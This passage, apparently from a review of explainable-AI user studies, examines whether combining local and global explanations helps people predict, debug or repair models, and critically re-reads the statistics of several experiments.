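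People can understand a model better without making better decisions. A doctor who learns that a classifier relies on the patient's position has discovered an important fault but still has to find the right diagnosis. Sun therefore separates utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal, from plausibility and faithfulness.

Simulatability would be a more direct test of understanding, but Kayser and colleagues decided against measuring it because predictions in radiology are too nuanced. It might be practical to ask people a narrower question, such as whether the classifier would still suggest pneumonia if a particular part of the X-ray were covered. Researchers could run the classifier on the edited image to get the answer, then compare how well people predicted it after seeing text, a saliency map, both or neither.

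## Do people understand a model better with local and global explanations together?

People who understand a model should be able to predict its outputs. Hase and Bansal therefore measured how well people could do this for two models before and after seeing explanations. One model labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used a table of personal details, such as age and education, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

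### Predicting a model's output

The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward simulation test, they studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions without being able to look back. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the outputs for edited inputs twice, the second time while seeing explanations of the original outputs. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by working out the correct label.

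Some participants saw one type of explanation: LIME weights, anchors, a series of edits that changed the output, or a similar example that the model had stored as a prototype. Another group saw all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, by type of data and type of test. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
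|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The combination did not clearly help, but the results are too imprecise to show that it failed. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from −7 to +15 points for text and from −10 to +11 for tabular data. On tabular data, LIME alone did 10.9 points better than the combination. If the two groups are treated as independent, the interval for this difference is about −3 to +24 points, so LIME may not work better alone. With 20 results in the table, chance alone would produce one significant result on average.

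In Hase and Bansal's study, participants had more practice in the second round, and no group repeated the test without explanations. Any improvement could therefore come partly from practice, though Hase and Bansal attribute it to the explanations, reasoning that nothing else changed between the two rounds.

The combination may have done worse in the forward test because participants had to remember the explanations. Those who saw all four explanations for 16 examples had 64 to remember, and some participants said it was hard to retain what they had learned. The combination did better in the counterfactual test, where the explanations stayed in view. However, neither change was significant, so memory is only a possible reason for the difference.

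The explanations also sometimes lacked the information people needed. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its output after an edit that changed three words, including "bittersweet", which became "teary". The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help them predict the new label. LIME gave all three changed words small weights, which suggested that the label would stay the same, but it became negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after people saw explanations.

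Participants still rated the combination second only to LIME for showing why the model gave its output, on both text (4.5 out of 7) and tables (5.1). Their ratings did not predict whether they answered correctly.

This experiment combined different methods more than different scopes. LIME, anchors and the series of edits each explain one prediction, and a prototype adds an example for comparison. Participants saw no summary of the whole model, so in the forward test they had to work out its general behaviour from local explanations.

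### Choosing which decisions to show

When people see a set of local explanations, the choice of cases affects what they learn about the whole model. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of this choice from the effect of explaining each case. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the game's usual points, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one lost points when a ghost caught it.

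The 133 participants watched short clips of each agent. Some saw randomly chosen moments, which mostly showed ordinary play. Others saw moments when the agent's choice mattered most, selected by a program called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. At each moment s, an agent has an estimate Q(s,a) of the future reward from each action a. The importance of the moment is

I(s) = highest Q(s,a) − second-highest Q(s,a).

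Suppose turning left is worth 10 and turning right is worth 9.8. The importance of that moment is the difference, 0.2, which is small because either move would do. If a ghost on the right reduces the value of turning that way to 2, the importance is 8. The program picks important moments that also differ from one another.

Half of the people in each condition also saw saliency maps over the clips. Participants selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, such as ghosts or power pills, and gained or lost points for their choices. They also chose, from each pair of agents, the one they would want to play on their behalf. A random guess about which agent played better would be right 50% of the time.

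| Clips shown | Score for choosing objects | Better player chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing important moments made people significantly better at identifying important objects, with or without saliency maps. It also helped them choose the better player when there were no maps. Adding saliency maps produced no significant improvement in either task. With random moments, the maps may have made people worse at identifying important objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, which implies a p-value of about 0.035 for a test in the opposite direction.

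Saliency maps may have helped people with a harder task, describing an agent's strategy in their own words. Participants who saw important moments scored 1.50 without maps and 2.13 with them (p = 0.088). Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps helped people understand how an agent used the objects. This is possible, but the difference was not significant, and it was one of 17 tests. Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. One participant did not know whether an agent should look around the whole board or concentrate on a small area.

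A saliency map is easier to use when it shows an obvious fault. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes a survey in which 31 students watched two agents play Breakout. One agent had learned to rely on "hint" pixels on the screen. At first, 67.7% thought that this agent was mainly using the ball. After they watched the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. These students could see the answer on the map, whereas with Pac-Man people had to infer a strategy from what the map highlighted.

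### Showing what an agent is trying to achieve

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the saliency maps with bar charts of expected rewards. They trained agents that estimate each type of reward separately and choose the action with the highest total:

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a),

where c is a type of reward. Suppose a driving agent expects 6 points for speed, 1 for changing lanes and 1 for being on the right if it stays in its lane, a total of 8. If it changes lanes, it expects 5, 5 and 1, a total of 11. It therefore changes lanes, and the bars show that the reward for doing so made the difference. Unlike a LIME explanation, the bars show the actual numbers behind the choice.

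Participants judged which of two rewards an agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally. They saw either frequent or important moments, with or without the bars. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both a driving game (127 participants) and Pac-Man (159 participants). Without the bars, showing important moments helped only in Pac-Man. Combining the bars with important moments did not significantly improve on the bars alone in either game.

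Septon and colleagues think combining local and global explanations helped when an agent valued two rewards almost equally. For example, one driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often people correctly judged this pair and a similarly close pair in Pac-Man.

| What participants saw | Speed or lane changes | Blue ghosts or normal pills |
|---|---|---|
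| Frequent moments | 18% | 12% |
| Important moments | 26% | 30% |
| Frequent moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Important moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

The driving result suggests a benefit, but the confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap considerably. In Pac-Man, adding the bars to important moments made almost no difference, and no group did better on that pair than the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three answers. These examples were also chosen from a larger set of comparisons, so they are weak evidence for the combination.

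The bars also had an advantage in this experiment because they nearly gave the answer. People could compare two bars to tell whether an agent preferred speed or lane changes. The bars might help less if people had to predict the agent's next move in unfamiliar traffic. People with bars also saw still images, while the others watched videos, so the format may account for some of the difference.

*CausalXRL* (2026) reports experts' opinions of another kind of explanation, diagrams of what influences an agent's decisions. The experts rated local diagrams 4.63 on average for helping them understand, and global ones 4.50. For providing sufficient information, the ratings were 4.38 and 3.75. The global diagrams did not show whether an influence was positive or negative. One expert agreed that an average could mislead when the direction varies between cases, but thought users might still want a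 general idea of the direction. The ratings do not measure whether either type of diagram helped the experts predict what an agent would do.

### Do people understand the explanations they prefer?

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) studied written explanations of heart-disease predictions, each made by a small decision tree. The local explanation gave the rule that put a patient in the high-risk group. The "global" explanation listed all the tree's rules for high risk and also gave the patient's own rule, so it combined both scopes.

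The analysis covers 49 people recruited online. After reading an explanation, they ticked the features they thought had influenced the model's prediction for the patient. The error is the share of all features they wrongly ticked or wrongly left unticked. They also rated, from 0 to 1, how well they understood what the model would do for another patient.

| Explanation | Error | Rated understanding |
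|---|---|---|
| Local, simpler tree | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Local, larger tree | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Global and local, simpler tree | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Global and local, larger tree | 0.30 | 0.74 |

People made significantly more errors with the combined explanations but thought they understood them about as well as the others. Sivaprasad and colleagues sorted participants into three groups by their responses. Two groups, totalling 38 people, rated the combined explanations highest, while the other 11 people preferred local ones. Similarly, the doctors who read chest X-rays preferred text explanations, although these led them to accept more wrong advice.

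The scoring exaggerates the disadvantage of the combined explanations. The question asked what had influenced one patient's prediction, but the answer key for a combined explanation included every feature in the tree. Suppose there are 11 features, the tree uses six of them, and the patient's rule uses three of those six. Someone who ticks exactly those three answers the question correctly but gets an error of 3/11, or 0.27, which is close to the average error for the larger tree.

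Some errors reflect real difficulties. The explanations used "even if" for features that seemed to contradict the prediction, such as a normal weight in a patient at high risk. About half or more of the participants left out these features. People also confused the different cholesterol measurements. Sivaprasad and colleagues did not ask participants to predict the model's output for another patient, which would have tested their self-reported understanding.

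### Finding mistakes

A global explanation might be enough to show someone looking for a fault that a model relies on the wrong thing, even if they can't predict every output. Radensky, Downey and colleagues tested this in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, using a program that recommends computer-science papers. Its global explanation lists the 80 terms that contribute most to its choices. A local explanation gives two to four terms that led it to recommend one paper.

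In a controlled experiment, 30 researchers examined recommendations on set topics. Fifteen saw local and global explanations separately, in random order, and 15 saw both together. They first judged which of six recommended papers were relevant, when only three were. They then guessed which of three relevant papers the program would rank last, a form of forward simulation. The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy in either task.

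Radensky and colleagues did find differences in speed for one topic, misinformation on social media. The program mostly recommended papers about the coronavirus, and the global list showed this with terms such as "covid". People who saw both explanations took longer to find irrelevant papers than people who saw either one alone. They also took longer to guess the low-ranked paper than people who saw only the global list. Reading two explanations takes more time, and here the second did not make people more accurate.

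Only 7 or 8 people used each type of explanation for this topic, and the researchers had not planned to analyse speed. They found no such differences for the other topic, educational technology for diverse users. For that topic, the program missed papers about gender, but a missing term is harder to notice in a list than an unwanted one. A follow-up with time limits also found no clear advantage for any type of explanation. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a global explanation alone is the most efficient way to find mistakes.

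Professionals can miss problems even when they have both global and local explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model of people's incomes with global importance scores, plots for single features and local explanations. Five used the SHAP software, and six used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had prepared six problems, and participants noticed about 2.5 of them on average.

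| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The model learned from 1994 data | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty mistakes are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Many high earners have a made-up age of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two features contain the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours fall into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

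Participants could notice the first two problems mostly through general knowledge of machine learning. They had to find the other four in the data or plots, and succeeded only 25% of the time. One participant saw that predicted income jumped at age 38, did not know why, and concluded that it made sense. On average, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable. Few people in any group raised suspicions about the data, the model or the tools. One participant who had seen the false plots wrote that the "charts in combination help you infer reasonable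 things about the model". The participant had combined the charts into a convincing story instead of checking whether they were right.

The study shows that having both local and global explanations is not enough. It had no group with only one view, so it does not show that several views made people miss more faults. Participants who used the separate curves read the plots more accurately and with less mental effort than those who used SHAP, which suggests that the clarity of each view also matters.

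In the 30-person study of kidney-injury predictions, an extra local explanation helped people recognise mistakes. Grouping local explanations may also help, because a fault that looks like an oddity in one case may become clear when it recurs among the model's mistakes. In *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations* (2018), Krause, Perer and Bertini let users compare explanations for different groups, such as right and wrong predictions. They report that this significantly improved users' ability to detect biases in data. The work was still in progress, so it supports the approach's promise more strongly than any estimate of how much it helps.

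### Improving the model

People repairing a model must decide what to change, and local and global explanations could both help. A local explanation can show why the recommender chose an irrelevant paper, while the global list shows which terms to adjust. Radensky and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment, in which 30 other researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving recommendations on topics they had chosen.

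Afterwards, people who had used both explanations agreed more strongly that they could explain how the program should change. The difference was significant against the global explanation alone (p = 0.015) and the local explanation alone (p = 0.030), but neither difference was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. People were also rating their own ability, and the researchers did not check whether the changes they had in mind would improve the recommendations.

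The controlled experiment did not confirm the result. Radensky and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to think of improvements for topics they had not chosen. They also changed the question to ask how the system "should be updated", which may have sounded more technical. Both reasons are plausible, but the original difference may also have been due to chance. Of the 30 people in the first experiment, nine said they forgot about the local explanations or rarely used them, so some people who were given both kinds may have relied mainly on the global ones.

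In Huber and colleagues' experiment, adding saliency maps to important moments did not significantly improve people's judgements of agents. Radensky and colleagues also describe the experiment as finding that people judged agents best with both local and global explanations, which its results do not support.

*EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) measured whether people actually improved a model. It asked 70 people with experience of caring for diabetes patients to change the training data of a model that predicts diabetes. Participants could remove features, exclude patients with extreme values or let a program correct problems such as duplicate data. The program then retrained the model and showed its new accuracy. Participants had 15 minutes to try as many changes as they liked.

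One group saw explanations of the model, with its main rules and most important features. Another saw explanations of the data, with the distribution of each feature and warnings about data quality. A third group saw both.

| Explanation | Participants who improved the model |
|---|---|
| Model only | 40% |
| Data only | 59.3% |
| Model and data | 88.8% |

The group with both explanations was significantly more accurate than either of the other groups. This is the clearest benefit of combining explanations in these experiments, but none of the explanations were local. The combination paired global information about the data with global information about the model. The two kinds of information seem useful for different parts of the task. For example, the importance scores show that the model relies on glucose, while the data view may show that some glucose values are implausible and need correcting.

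The percentages don't match the group sizes that Bhattacharya and colleagues report. They list 25 people in the data group and 27 in the model group, but 59.3% corresponds to 16 of 27 people and 40% to 10 of 25. They may have switched the labels. A switch would affect only the comparison between the single explanations, which was not significant.

The second problem is that dropout may have been uneven, which could affect the main result. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not finish the task or answer every question. Only 18 people remained in the group with both explanations. If each group began with about 31 people, this group lost about 13, compared with 4 to 6 in each of the others. People who found the larger dashboard overwhelming may have been more likely to leave. Counting everyone who left as unsuccessful would reduce the group's success rate to about 52%,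 the same as the rate for the better single explanation. However, the groups may have started with different numbers of people, in which case the difference in dropout would be smaller.

Participants with both types of explanation also reported a significantly higher workload, but they did not score higher on a test of how well they understood the system. They may have improved the model partly by trying changes and watching the accuracy, which does not require knowing why a change worked. Some of the improvement in accuracy may also be due to luck, because participants kept the settings that scored best on one test set. Testing the final models on new patients would show how much of the improvement was real.

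In separate interviews, 11 of 30 healthcare workers said that local explanations would make the global ones more useful. One wanted information about individual patients to plan their care. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest letting users open the records behind a rule to see whether an unusual value belongs to a real patient or is an error in the data. A test of this idea would need one group with only local explanations, one with only global explanations and one with both. It would measure participants' predictions for new patients and the accuracy of the repaired model.
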